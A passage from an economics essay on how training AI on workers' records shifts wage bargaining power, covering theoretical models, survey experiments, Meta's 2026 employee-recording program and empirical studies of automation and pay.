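Bargaining together over wages alone would not produce the higher wage in the last row. If the firm owned the records, a strike by all three workers would leave it with 60 from each position, or 180 in total. Agreement would add 120, the union would take half of that, and each worker would again get 20. The higher wage comes from the union's power to withdraw the AI as well as the labor. Few unions are now close to having that power. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that about 38 percent of surveyed union members had at least one contract provision on automated management or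 surveillance tools, and that provisions giving workers even the right to see the data were the rarest.

If workers would record everything no matter who owned the records, the firm would rather own them, since at a Q of 60 it then makes 80 per position instead of 50. If workers would hide what they know from a firm that owned the records, the firm could do better under collective ownership. In the extreme case above, it makes only 50 over the two periods, but would make 100 if it shared control with a union.

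### How much depends on duplicate records

Individual ownership looks so weak in the table because any worker's records can replace any other's. If each of the three workers' records instead added 20 to Q, a worker who withdrew hers would reduce the firm's fallback to 40 and earn a wage of 30. That is more than 20 but still well below 50, because she cannot withdraw the other two-thirds of the records. If the AI needed all three sets of records to work, any one worker could disable it, and her wage would return to 50. Cullen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that records are substitutes.

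Their assumption seems reasonable for routine work. Thousands of support agents answer similar questions about passwords and payroll settings, so losing one agent's chats would hardly affect the model. The assumption is less convincing for unusual problems, where the tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had so few examples that it sometimes offered no suggestion. If workers owned their data individually, someone with the only good records of a rare fault would have something to sell. A right to sell one's own data would therefore be worth most to the specialists who already have the most leverage.

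Specialists also pose a problem for collective ownership. Cullen and colleagues show only that workers as a group do better, and they acknowledge that their theory leaves out conflicts within the union. Without AI, three workers with skills of 160, 70 and 70 would earn 80, 35 and 35. Splitting the same total equally would give each of them 50, so the specialist would do better on her own. The union could avoid this by paying members according to what they contribute, which is possible in the theory because everyone can observe first-period contributions before the second negotiation. In a real union, members would have to agree on whose records had made the AI good, which is often hard to tell.

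The collective right would also have to bind every member. If 1,000 workers hold duplicate records, the firm needs only one of them to sell. With those records it could cut each worker's wage by 30 and save 30,000, while the seller would lose only 30 in wages, so both would gain from almost any price between those two amounts. A data pool that members could leave at will would therefore be fragile, for much the same reason that the pickers in Klein and colleagues' peach orchard had to keep other pickers out. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* extends the case for joint bargaining beyond the workplace, to guilds or syndicates of people who produce information for AI builders. Their members would face the same temptation to sell separately wherever one member's material could replace another's.

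### If the worker can leave

So far we have assumed that the worker has no other job offer. An offer from another employer would raise her pay, but it would not by itself reduce how much pay she loses because of the AI. The technician who could earn 30 elsewhere still lost 30 when her firm's fallback rose from 0 to 60.

An outside offer of 30 keeps her wage from falling below 30, the level it reaches when Q is 70. If Q rises to 80, she and the firm do better apart, so she leaves while she is still better at the job than the AI. This cannot happen in the original theory. Mobility protects her income but also makes the AI more likely to replace her.

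This protection lasts only as long as her outside offer does. Other employers may buy a similar AI, especially if an outside developer built it, as happened at the software company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study. If her offer then falls from 30 to 10, her wage at a Q of 60 drops from 35 to 25. Even if rival firms bid until she received everything she added to a position, her pay would not fully recover. If each firm could get 60 from that position without her, she would add 40, compared with 100 before the AI.

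Knowledge that many employers want normally protects a worker, but a developer also has the most reason to put it into a product and sell it to all of them. Knowledge of one plant's quirks has no such market, but the plant's owner can record it, and the worker then has no outside offer to fall back on. A worker is safest when other employers want her skill and none of them can yet get it from an AI.

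### If the AI makes her skill more valuable

The theory also assumes that a skilled worker and an AI cannot produce more together than either could alone. The firm gets whichever of their separate outputs is larger. Dropping this assumption could change the results more than mobility does. If the AI raises her output from 100 to 130 while giving the firm a fallback of 60, agreement adds 70 and her wage falls from 50 to 35. To keep her old wage, she would have to produce 160. In general, her pay rises only if the AI adds more to what she and the firm can produce together than to what the firm can produce without her.

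The most skilled support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study fell far short of that standard because the tool did not significantly raise the number of issues they resolved. But a surgeon or a lawyer might use an AI to take on far harder cases, which a novice with the same AI could not handle. According to MIT News, Danielle Li, who co-developed the theory, advised in the *Financial Times* that workers build complementary capabilities or find ways to scale their expertise through AI. Either would raise what workers produce with the AI, but the second would help them bargain only if they, and not just their employer, could decide how the scaled-up expertise is used.

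*Beyond job displacement*, from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, describes an article in which Autor and the computer scientist Neil Thompson argue that wages depend on which parts of a job AI takes over, as well as how much of it. A technician may become harder to replace if an AI fills in her forms and leaves her more time to find faults, but almost anyone can do what remains of her job if the AI finds the faults and leaves her the forms.

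New kinds of work could help her more. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could extend human judgment and make new tasks possible, and that firms and developers currently invest too little in this. They distinguish five kinds of technological change and consider only the creation of new tasks unambiguously good for workers. Two of the other kinds are automation and the leveling of expertise, which the support tool did. Cullen and colleagues' AI can do both, but it never gives anyone a new task.

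Suppose it did. The AI takes over the worker's old job and produces 60, while she moves to a new task where she produces 100 and the AI is useless. The firm has 160 if she stays and 60 if she goes. Agreement adds 100 again, so she earns 50 and the firm keeps 110. She has her old wage back, and the firm makes more than before. But if the firm records her new work as it recorded the old, her wage stays at 50 only until the AI has learned the new task too.

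## What workers can do while the model still needs them

Until an AI has learned a job, the firm depends on its workers for both the work itself and examples of how to do it. The firm can usually tell whether workers are doing the work. If a support agent stops answering customers, the week's figures will show it. But if she answers everyone and closes each hard case with "resolved by phone", her figures look normal, and the model learns almost nothing from her. Gans and Landry describe other ways workers can withhold what they know, such as leaving out context when diagnosing a problem or leaving exceptions unlabeled.

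A worker may have more leverage while the model is learning than she had before the firm bought it. She can use that leverage only if she knows what the records are for and the firm cannot easily get the same examples elsewhere.

### What workers do once they know

Cullen and colleagues tested whether workers share less once they know that their records can train AI. They recruited employed Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and randomly assigned them to watch one of two short videos. Both showed AI doing office tasks, such as writing to customers and drafting presentations, but only one explained that developers can train such systems on data from monitoring employees. Since both groups saw what AI can do, any difference between them should come from learning about the training data.

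The September 2025 draft, with 1,039 participants, mostly reports what people said they would do. Large majorities reported undocumented expertise in project management, software, data analysis and dealing with clients, so most had something to withhold. Those who saw the video about training data were more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or leave their work undocumented. Among participants who kept useful work information in private messages or their own AI prompts, those who had seen the video were about 6 percent less willing to share any of it with their employer.

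The video also made participants 10 percent more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring individual work, but only 3 percent more likely to accept one for a ban on AI that automates core parts of the job. Some of them may simply dislike being watched. If participants had been thinking mainly about their future bargaining position, one might expect the automation ban to appeal to them at least as much.

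People can state an intention without giving anything up, so a choice involving money is better evidence. Many people on Prolific rely on surveys for extra income, and an AI that answers surveys could replace them. The March 2026 draft reports on 971 participants, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Cullen and colleagues offered them a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Of those who had seen the video about training data, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. Those who had seen it were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing rate of pay.

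The gap of 16 percentage points is too large to be chance with nearly 500 people in each group, and those who refused gave up real money. But refusing to sell survey answers is much easier than holding back knowledge at work, where a manager may notice and colleagues may need the notes. The video may have made people think about privacy as well as their future earnings. Of those who knew how developers could use the data, 59 percent still sold it for $10.

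Employees have less open options than refusal. Gans and Landry cite the 2026 draft's finding that 91 percent of full-time US workers surveyed named at least one way to limit what their employer records, usually by changing how they communicate or document their work. This figure reflects what workers believe they could do, and nobody has yet measured how often they do it or how much worse the resulting models are.

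### Why a firm may have to pay more during training

Gans and Landry start from a standard theory of why firms pay more than they need to fill a job. The economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz proposed in 1984 that firms do this because they cannot watch everyone all the time, and an employee with a well-paid job will work hard to keep it.

Suppose an employee values the effort she saves by shirking, meaning doing no work, at $1,000 a month. If she shirks, the firm has a 10 percent chance each month of catching and dismissing her. She will work only if having the job is worth at least $10,000 more to her than being without it, because a 10 percent chance of losing $10,000 offsets the $1,000 she gains by shirking. That $10,000 is her rent, here counted over her whole expected time in the job.

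Now the firm installs an AI that learns from her work and will take over the job when its training is complete. Suppose that if she works normally, the training has a 5 percent chance of finishing in any month. If she shirks, the AI has nothing to learn from and the training does not advance. Shirking still brings a 10 percent monthly risk of dismissal, but it removes the 5 percent risk that she will work herself out of a job. Dismissal has become a weaker threat, and the firm must make the job worth $20,000 to keep her working. In general:

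rent needed = monthly cost of effort ÷ (monthly chance of catching a shirker − monthly chance that training finishes)

The table also gives the monthly wage, above what she would have without the job, that produces each rent if she discounts the future by 1 percent a month. This wage has to compensate her for her effort and include a return on the rent that allows for the chance of losing it.

| Training | Monthly chance of finishing | Rent needed | Monthly wage |
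|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | $10,000 | $1,100 |
| Slow (50 months on average) | 2% | $12,500 | $1,375 |
| Medium (20 months) | 5% | $20,000 | $2,200 |
| Fast (12.5 months) | 8% | $50,000 | $5,500 |

Part of the higher wage makes up for the job being temporary, but the rent rises too, so the worker is better off than if the AI did not exist. She does not need a rare skill to benefit. In Gans and Landry's theory, the firm can immediately replace anyone it dismisses with an identical worker, but it would have to pay the replacement the same wage because he would be just as tempted to shirk.

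If she produces $2,000 a month, her wage in the medium row is more than she produces. The firm may still gain, because she is also building an asset that it will own. Without the AI, the firm would not offer a job that cost more than it produced. But if the AI can learn only at the fast rate, the firm may decide that the finished system is not worth a wage of $5,500 a month and hire nobody, in which case the AI eliminates the job without ever learning to do it.

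A firm that can choose how fast to train may prefer to train slowly. Moving from the medium to the fast rate would cost it another $30,000 in rent. If finishing sooner adds less than that to the total gain, the firm is better off staying at the medium rate. Gans and Landry call this the rent limit.

The threat of obstruction also limits how fast the firm can train the model. A worker can keep producing as usual but in a way that teaches the AI nothing, as the support agent does when she moves hard cases to the phone. This takes as much effort as cooperating, so she chooses whichever is less likely to lose her the job. Suppose the firm has a 3 percent chance of catching her obstructing in any month. If cooperating brings a 5 percent monthly chance that training finishes, obstruction is safer. Paying her more does not help, because it only gives her more to lose when training ends. To get her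 to cooperate, the firm has to catch obstruction more often or slow training until the chance of finishing is 3 percent a month, in which case training takes almost three years on average. Because she cooperates at that speed, an outsider would see a slow rollout but no sabotage.

The firm can avoid both limits by paying a bonus when training is complete. If the bonus is $10,000, the same as the worker's rent without AI, she no longer loses anything when the training succeeds. Dismissal for shirking is then as strong a threat as before, and she has no reason to obstruct the training. The firm can train at full speed on a wage of $1,100. The bonus also removes her gain from the AI, leaving her exactly as well off as she would have been without AI.

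A worker promised a bonus for helping to train the system would have to trust the firm to pay it. Once the system works, the firm gains by denying that her cooperation completed it, which is easy if hundreds of people supplied the records. Bonuses should therefore be more common where outsiders can verify that training is complete, for example by checking that the system passes an agreed test.

Cullen and colleagues predict that wages will fall after the AI has learned. The higher pay that Gans and Landry describe comes earlier, while the firm still needs effort it cannot see. A support center might pay its agents more during a year of training, then dismiss half of them and pay the rest less. Whether an agent gains overall depends on how long the training lasts and whether she keeps her job afterward.

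The early increase also depends on how well the firm can monitor its workers, and software that records their work for training can reveal who is idle. Suppose the recordings raise the monthly chance of catching a shirker from 10 to 20 percent. With training at 5 percent a month, the rent needed falls to about $6,700, less than she had before the AI. A promise not to use the recordings to judge performance can therefore be worth money to workers as well as protect their privacy.

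### Workers who train their own copy

In some jobs, the worker decides how much to teach the AI. She might give it samples of her writing, explain her past decisions or rate its drafts. Wu and Sundararajan study a worker who can train a "digital twin" in this way. The manager sees how much she has trained it and then either offers her a contract or uses the twin alone. He cannot see how hard she works, so he pays her a bonus only when the result is good.

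Suppose she gets a good result 80 percent of the time with hard work and 40 percent of the time without it, and the effort is as bad for her as losing 10. Hard work raises her chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 25 to make the effort worthwhile. With a bonus of 25, she earns 20 on average, or 10 after subtracting her effort. The table compares this with three possible effects of training. Once she has a twin, "without effort" means she leaves the work to it.

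| Effect of training | Good results with effort | Good results without effort | Cost of effort | Bonus | Her average gain | She keeps the job if a good result is worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 40% | 10 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| The twin improves most on its own | 90% | 60% | 10 | 33 | 20 | 100 |
| Only their joint work improves | 90% | 40% | 10 | 20 | 8 | 36 |
| The work gets easier | 80% | 40% | 6 | 15 | 6 | 30 |

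She gains from training the twin only in the second row, where the work it does alone improves faster than the work they do together. A good result is then weaker evidence of her effort, so the manager has to offer a bigger bonus. In the third row, a good result is stronger evidence of effort, so he can pay her less. In the last row, her work gets easier, but her bonus falls by more than the effort she saves. A worker who thinks ahead would hold back from training the twin in the third and last rows, although the training would raise the total value of the work.

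The second row is also the riskiest. With the twin at 60 percent, her effort adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a good result and costs the manager 30 on average. If a good result is worth 200 to him, she adds 60 and keeps the job. If it is worth 80, she adds 24, which is less than she costs, and he uses the twin alone. Wu and Sundararajan therefore expect workers to be at greater risk of replacement in low-stakes work, such as making pictures for a blog, than in surgery, where slightly worse results can do great harm. The manager would also have a reason to keep her if the twin got worse without fresh training.

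A worker who thinks only about the present would train the twin as much as possible, because this makes her current work easier or more successful. Wu and Sundararajan find that the immediate benefits tend to be greatest in the same settings where the twin is most likely to replace her later. This mistake seems especially likely while AI tools are new and employees judge them by the time they save.

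A better twin can raise her pay here, while in Cullen and colleagues' theory a better AI lowers her later wage if the firm owns the records. The difference comes from how the firm sets pay. If the firm bargains with her, whatever the AI can do without her weakens her position. If the firm makes an offer designed to keep her working hard, a more capable AI can raise her pay by making her effort harder to see, until the firm no longer needs her. Bargaining probably better describes senior experts who negotiate their own terms, and the second case better describes support agents on a standard contract. Neither Wu and Sundararajan nor Gans and Landry test their predictions against pay data.

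### Meta's recording program

In April 2026, Meta told employees it was installing software on its US staff's computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional pictures of their screens. It wanted the recordings to train AI agents to use computers as people do, including choosing from dropdown menus, as Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports. Staff could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work", according to one memo. In another, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta said it would not use the recordings to assess performance.

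Meta was also about to lay off about 10 percent of its workforce, some 8,000 people, starting on May 20. Many employees saw the program as a step toward automating their own jobs, according to The Next Web (2026), but they could not opt out. In May, some distributed flyers pointing colleagues to a petition, which more than 1,600 people signed. The flyers and the petition both cited the US law that protects workers who organize to improve their conditions, Allwork.Space reports. In Britain, where the software was not in use, Meta employees began a union drive. One organizer said in Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* that they hoped to grow from hundreds of members to thousands.

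Meta made its first concessions on June 2, when it told employees in a memo that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions. It also acknowledged their concerns about personal data and control, and their complaints that the software drained their batteries (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*). Some employees still wanted Meta to end the program.

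Later that month, an engineer discovered that anyone inside the company could open the collected data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that a security notice listed private conversations and staff performance information among the exposed records. The petition had warned of this kind of exposure. Employees filled internal forums with criticism, and Meta suspended the whole program, saying that it would investigate and had no sign that staff had misused the data. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that the decision surprised some employees.

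Two months later, in mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the program was still suspended. By then, more than 1,800 people had signed the petition. Meta said it had not permanently canceled the program and indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned. Meta had not said whether it had trained any models on the data.

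The petitioners had numbers, publicity and a credible warning about security, and their individual know-how had little to do with this outcome. Almost anyone at Meta can demonstrate a dropdown menu, so the company would hardly have missed one engineer's recordings, however rare her other skills. The 1,800 petitioners were only about 2 percent of Meta's worldwide staff, so they did not need a majority.

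The petition's own effect is harder to determine. Meta granted the pauses and exemptions after weeks of protest, and its memo was a direct response to employees' complaints. But it suspended the program only after the data exposure, which could have stopped the program without a petition. The protest probably did influence the terms on which recording could return, because the petitioners had asked Meta to make participation optional or cancel the program, and fixing a security fault would not require making it optional. Meta's concessions covered only the recording, not pay or protection from layoffs.

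### When holding back no longer works

Workers who withhold their expertise protect only what the firm has not yet recorded. A support agent who starts taking hard cases by phone today cannot remove five years of chats from the archive. Meta's data-collection software had been running for about two months when the company suspended it, and the suspension did not by itself erase the data already collected. Withholding therefore gives workers the most leverage in jobs that leave few records and when the knowledge is recently acquired.

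A worker also has little to bargain with if her colleagues cooperate. The survey participants who refused $10 kept their answers out of the training data, but a buyer could still have obtained data from more than half of the people who had seen the video. If Meta brings its program back as a voluntary one, most employees could refuse and the company might still get recordings from thousands of others, which would be plenty for training a model to use menus.

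Firms can also hire outsiders to produce examples. In a leaked recording of a company meeting, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that AI models learn from watching "really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to provide examples, WIRED reports. If he is right, Meta's staff had some leverage as a group, because the contractors' examples would have been worse. But contractors who were good enough to teach the task would still weaken that leverage, even if they were less capable than the employees. A law firm could probably pay retired lawyers to demonstrate how to review a standard lease, but it would find it much harder to hire an outsider who knows why one particular client always rejects a certain clause.

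Workers would lose more of this leverage if models could learn a job from a few examples. A firm that needs 10,000 annotated cases must get many experts to cooperate, or a few to cooperate for a long time. If it needs only 50, it could get them from one willing expert in a week and pay her generously. Epoch AI's tests showed that general-purpose models could not yet learn this way reliably in late 2026. As models improve, workers whose knowledge is widely shared will probably lose leverage first, because a general model can learn most of that knowledge elsewhere and needs only a little help with the rest.

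The work may also change in ways that make expertise harder to withhold. Bosworth wanted Meta's agents to detect automatically where employees felt they had to intervene, so that the agents could do better next time. In such a job, each correction is a training example. An employee who wants to keep her judgment out of the model would have to let its mistakes stand, and her manager would see them in the finished work.

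## What pay and employment data show about lost bargaining power

Cullen and colleagues predict that a trained model can lower a worker's pay even if she still does the whole job. Pay data can test this only if researchers separate a loss of bargaining power from a fall in demand for her work, because both reduce wages.

Suppose again that a technician and her firm produce 100 together and nothing apart, and that each gets 50. If customers start buying less of what her machines make, and the pair's output is worth 70, she gets 35, which is still half. If customers buy as much as before, but the firm trains a model that would let it produce 30 without her, she also gets 35, but out of 100.

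| Situation | Output | Firm's fallback | Her pay | Pay as a share of output | Share of its income from the job that the firm loses if she quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 100% |
| Demand falls | 70 | 0 | 35 | 50% | 100% |
| Firm has a partial copy of her know-how | 100 | 30 | 35 | 35% | 54% |

A drop in her pay from 50 to 35 is therefore ambiguous without a measure of what she contributes. Job counts are even less informative, because she keeps her job in all three rows.

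### What being hard to replace was worth before AI

When a worker dies unexpectedly, neither the firm nor the worker has chosen the departure. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used German social security records to study about 34,000 such deaths at firms with fewer than 30 employees. They excluded the deaths of workers who had spent time in hospital or had a long illness in the previous five years, and compared each firm with a similar one where nobody had died that year.

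A worker's death would raise colleagues' pay only if the firm could not immediately hire an equally good replacement at the going rate, because the remaining workers would then become more valuable and the firm would pay more to keep them. In the year after a death, full-time colleagues earned €187 more on average, a rise of about 0.7 percent, and were slightly more likely to stay. Together, colleagues' extra earnings came to about €4,200 over five years, or 13 percent of the deceased's annual earnings. Firms were also slow to fill the gap, hiring only 0.4 extra people on average in the first year and another 0.3 over the next two.

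The effect varied with the skills the firm had lost. Raises were largest for colleagues in the deceased worker's broad line of work, who could presumably take over some of the tasks. In occupations where pay rises little with experience, a death hardly changed colleagues' pay, while in more specialized occupations it raised their pay by around €200 in the first year. Over five years, the effect was clear only when the deceased had worked at the firm for more than ten years.

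When managers or highly educated workers died, their colleagues' pay did not rise. If anything, it fell, especially in other occupations. Jäger and Heining (2022), an earlier version of the study, reported this fall with more confidence, while the 2024 version describes the estimates for managers as imprecise. A fall would make sense where colleagues depend on an expert. If the only engineer who understands a product dies, the people who sell it become less useful to the firm. Colleagues' raises may therefore be a poor guide to how much a firm depends on its top experts.

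Jäger and colleagues also fitted a model of hiring and pay to these results. It implies that replacing a worker cost the firms between 65 and 278 percent of the worker's annual salary, whereas surveys of what firms spend on recruitment and training typically give about one month's pay. The model's figures also include what a firm loses while a newcomer learns the job. The tool in *Generative AI at Work* reduced this loss by getting new support agents up to speed in months. The exact size of the estimate is unreliable, though. When Jäger and colleagues assumed stronger competition between firms, it rose to 440 percent, and the model could fit the data only if new hires were paid negative wages.

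Workers who are hard to replace can also claim more when their firm does well. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues linked US patent applications from about 2001 to 2011 to tax records. They compared firms whose first application the patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose first application it initially rejected. Most patents are worth little, so the main results concern the fifth with the highest predicted value. Winning one of these patents raised a firm's annual surplus (payroll plus profits before interest, taxes and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee and average pay by about $3,700.

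Most of that money went to employees who already worked at the firm when it applied for the patent. They earned about $7,800 more a year, while the starting pay of new hires did not detectably change. For each extra dollar of surplus per worker, the longer-serving employees' pay rose by about 61 cents, or 48 cents excluding inventors. The better-paid half gained most and also became more likely to stay. New hires worked for the same firm with the same patent, but the firm could have hired someone else instead. Kline and colleagues estimate that replacing one of the longer-serving employees cost about as much as a new hire earns in a year.

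Know-how may not explain all of this. Company officers did especially well, and men's pay rose much more than women's, so some people may have gained because they had more say over who got the money. Still, both studies come close to measuring bargaining power itself, because they compare firms facing similar demand for labor. They mostly cover small firms, where one person may be the only one who knows how something works, whereas a single resignation would have little effect on a support center with thousands of agents.

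### What automation has done to rents

A firm saves most by automating jobs that pay more than the people in them could earn elsewhere. Suppose two workers could each produce $20 an hour in an ordinary job. One earns $20 in such a job, while the other earns $30 because a union contract or an industry custom keeps pay high. A machine could do either job for $25 an hour, so the firm replaces only the worker earning $30 and saves $5 an hour. She takes an ordinary job and loses $10 an hour. The firm and the replaced worker are together $5 an hour worse off, because the firm now spends $25 on a machine to free a worker who produces only $20 elsewhere.

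Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, studied US data from 1980 to 2016. Within the demographic groups most exposed to automation, it hurt wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where jobs with high rents (pay above what workers could earn elsewhere) are likely to be. They also identified high-rent jobs more directly, for example by low quit rates, and found that exposed groups had moved out of these jobs more than other groups had. On average, the jobs that workers lost to automation had paid about 35 percent more than those workers' alternatives.

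They estimate that automation accounts for 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups since 1980. Lower demand for the exposed groups' labor explains 42 percentage points of this, and lost rents explain the other 10. They also estimate that the loss of high-rent jobs canceled out 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. If they are right, automating to avoid high wages has been costly for the whole economy, much as Williamson expected standardized jobs to be for a single firm.

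The theory of trained models predicts that good jobs will get worse as well as disappear, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence is only about good jobs disappearing. They do not show that workers who keep their jobs have less bargaining power afterward. They hold each job's pay premium fixed, so in their theory a worker can lose it only by losing the job. They also exclude high pay for specialized skills from their definition of rents, which leaves out much of what a technician with rare know-how might lose.

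### How a threat can lower pay

The option to automate a job later can lower its pay even if the firm never uses it, because the option improves the firm's fallback in wage bargaining. Leduc and Liu (2020) added this option to a standard model of how firms and job seekers find each other in *Robots or Workers?*. In the model, a firm with an empty position first learns what a robot would cost. It buys the robot if the cost is low enough and otherwise advertises for a worker. If it doesn't find one, the position stays open and the firm may get another chance to automate it.

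Suppose a worker would produce 100 and a robot would bring the firm 50 after costs. There is a 40 percent chance that robots will become cheap enough to use, so the firm can expect 20 on average if pay talks fail. The worker gets half of the remaining 80, so her pay is 40 instead of 50. She earns 10 less even if no robot ever arrives. If the chance rises to 80 percent, her pay falls to 30.

The same option makes an open position more valuable to a firm, because the position is less likely to go unused. Firms therefore create more positions, and employment can rise while workers' bargaining power falls. Someone who looked only at the number of jobs might then think that workers had strong bargaining power.

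In the San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), the same two economists used an estimated version of the model to explain why workers' share of US business income fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to 56 percent in 2018. They calculated that the share would have fallen only to about 59.5 percent if automation had stayed at its long-run average, so automation would account for about half of the decline.

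This evidence is weaker than it may seem because Leduc and Liu never observed a wage negotiation. They assumed that pay works as in the model, then chose the model's settings to fit US figures on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity. The result is an estimate of how large the threat effect would be if that assumption were right. Other explanations for the decline include weaker unions, outsourcing, and contracts that stop people from moving to competitors. Leduc and Liu wrote in their 2020 paper that the model's implications concern how labor's share moves over the business cycle, not its long-term trend. The published version, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024), also focuses on the cycle.

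Other economists have looked for effects of the automation threat in data on individual jobs and firms. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found lower wages and smaller pay gains from experience in US occupations that score high on an index of how easily machines could do the work. But demand for these workers may have been falling for other reasons, which would also lower their wages.

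*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) compares what German manufacturers pay workers with what an additional worker brings in, a measure that can better separate the two explanations. On average, manufacturers paid 79 cents for each euro an additional worker brought in. In East Germany, where unions are weaker, employers in regions more exposed to industrial robots gained power over workers who do routine tasks. Local conditions might have affected both robot use and pay, so Byambasuren predicted each region's exposure from robot use in other high-income European countries.

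Arnoud, by contrast, found that the threat lowered wages more where unions were stronger. Both results could be right if union members have more rent to lose but a strong enough union can stop the employer from taking it. Neither study concerns copied expertise. An industrial robot can threaten a welder's job without containing any of that welder's knowledge.

### Pay and hiring since ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 suddenly made much written knowledge easy to use at work. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) asked whether this had changed how much employers pay for schooling and for experience. Using US survey data from 2018 to June 2026, they compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed.

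Before the release, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 percent more pay in the exposed occupations. Afterward, that premium fell by a little over half a percentage point relative to the other occupations. The premium for another year of experience rose by about 0.26 percentage points for someone three years out of school, showed no clear change at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 points at twenty-five. The early gains outweighed the later losses, so someone with 25 years of experience still gained roughly 2 percent in pay relative to a newcomer with the same schooling.

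The changes began with the release of ChatGPT, and a similar test that used the start of the pandemic as the cutoff found no such changes. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI now supplies much of what people learn from books, which makes judgment gained through practice more valuable. Later in their careers, some of what people know is routines for older technology, and these routines lose value.

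This evidence concerns the price of skills and does not measure bargaining power. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that workers in an occupation are paid the same share of what they contribute, whatever their schooling or experience. If everyone in an occupation lost bargaining power equally, their method would treat the loss as a general change in pay. If veterans lost more, perhaps because their firms held the most records of their work, the loss would look the same as experience becoming obsolete. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also acknowledge that the young people who kept jobs in exposed occupations may have been unusually able, which would make early experience look more valuable than it is.

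Average pay can stay the same while these premiums change. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a Danish study in which Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and ruled out average earnings effects larger than 1 percent.

The clearest evidence on young workers concerns the number of jobs. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that an earlier study by the same researchers found no comparable change for senior workers. These figures measure demand for labor rather than leverage. Most workers that young had little leverage to lose, because few have knowledge of a firm that would be hard to replace.

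The figures also count against the simple account that firms are replacing expensive experts with novices who use AI to draw on the experts' knowledge. If firms were doing that on a large scale, they should be hiring more novices. They may instead be giving AI the work that novices used to do, which would leave the experts' position largely unchanged for now.

Freelancers agree on a new price for each job, so a loss of bargaining power should affect their pay sooner than it affects salaried workers' pay. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) examines freelancers on the platform Upwork. After ChatGPT came out, those in exposed occupations such as writing got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less than one would otherwise expect. That is about 3 percent less per job, although the jobs may have been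 smaller. Freelancers with strong track records did no better than the rest and may have done worse.

A client who can get a passable draft from ChatGPT needs fewer writers and can bargain harder with those he still hires, so the fall in earnings reflects both lower demand and weaker bargaining power. The clients used a general model that anyone could buy, not one a firm had trained on a particular writer's work. The study also covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release, when models were far weaker than they are now.

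### When expertise becomes scarcer

Codifying expertise could also strengthen some workers' position. Autor and Thompson studied US occupations over four decades and found that pay rose where automation had removed the less expert tasks. MIT Sloan gives the example of bookkeepers and accounting clerks. Computers took over many of their tasks between 1980 and 2018, and employment fell by a third. Yet real hourly pay rose by nearly 40 percent, because the remaining work required more expertise and fewer people could do it. Autor and Thompson also found that pay fell and employment grew where automation had removed the expert tasks, because more people could then do the job.

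Many bookkeepers lost their jobs, but those who stayed were probably harder to replace than before, which employment figures alone would not show. The rise in average pay does not prove this, because the average would have gone up even without raises if the people who left were mainly the lowest-paid clerks. Pay also rose because demand for expertise increased relative to its supply, and Autor and Thompson did not measure what share of the value bookkeepers contributed went to them as pay.

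Whether today's experts can expect the same depends on what the AI has learned. Bookkeeping software contained rules that anyone could look up, but not the judgment of an office's best bookkeeper. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat generative AI similarly, as a source of codified knowledge that makes practical judgment more valuable. They note that other economists, including Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, assume the opposite, that AI supplies the knowledge specific to a situation. That assumption fits a model that a firm has fine-tuned on its top performers' cases, while the codified-knowledge assumption better fits a general chatbot.

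Both could therefore be right about different systems, or about different years. If firms get good at training models on their own records, the reward for experience should start to fall in jobs that leave detailed records, such as technical support, and fall less in jobs done mostly face to face or by hand. To test this, Levy Yeyati and colleagues would need to regroup occupations by the quality of their records, because they currently group them by how much the required abilities overlap with what AI can do.

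### What would settle the question

None of these studies tracked workers' pay before and after their firm trained a model on their records. A study that did so could compare pay with contribution and measure how much it costs the firm when someone leaves.

| Main effect of the model | Worker's contribution | Pay as a share of contribution | Cost to the firm of a sudden departure |
|---|---|---|---|
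| Demand for her work falls | Falls | Steady | Falls in line with her contribution |
| She loses bargaining power | Steady | Falls | Falls while her output stays the same |
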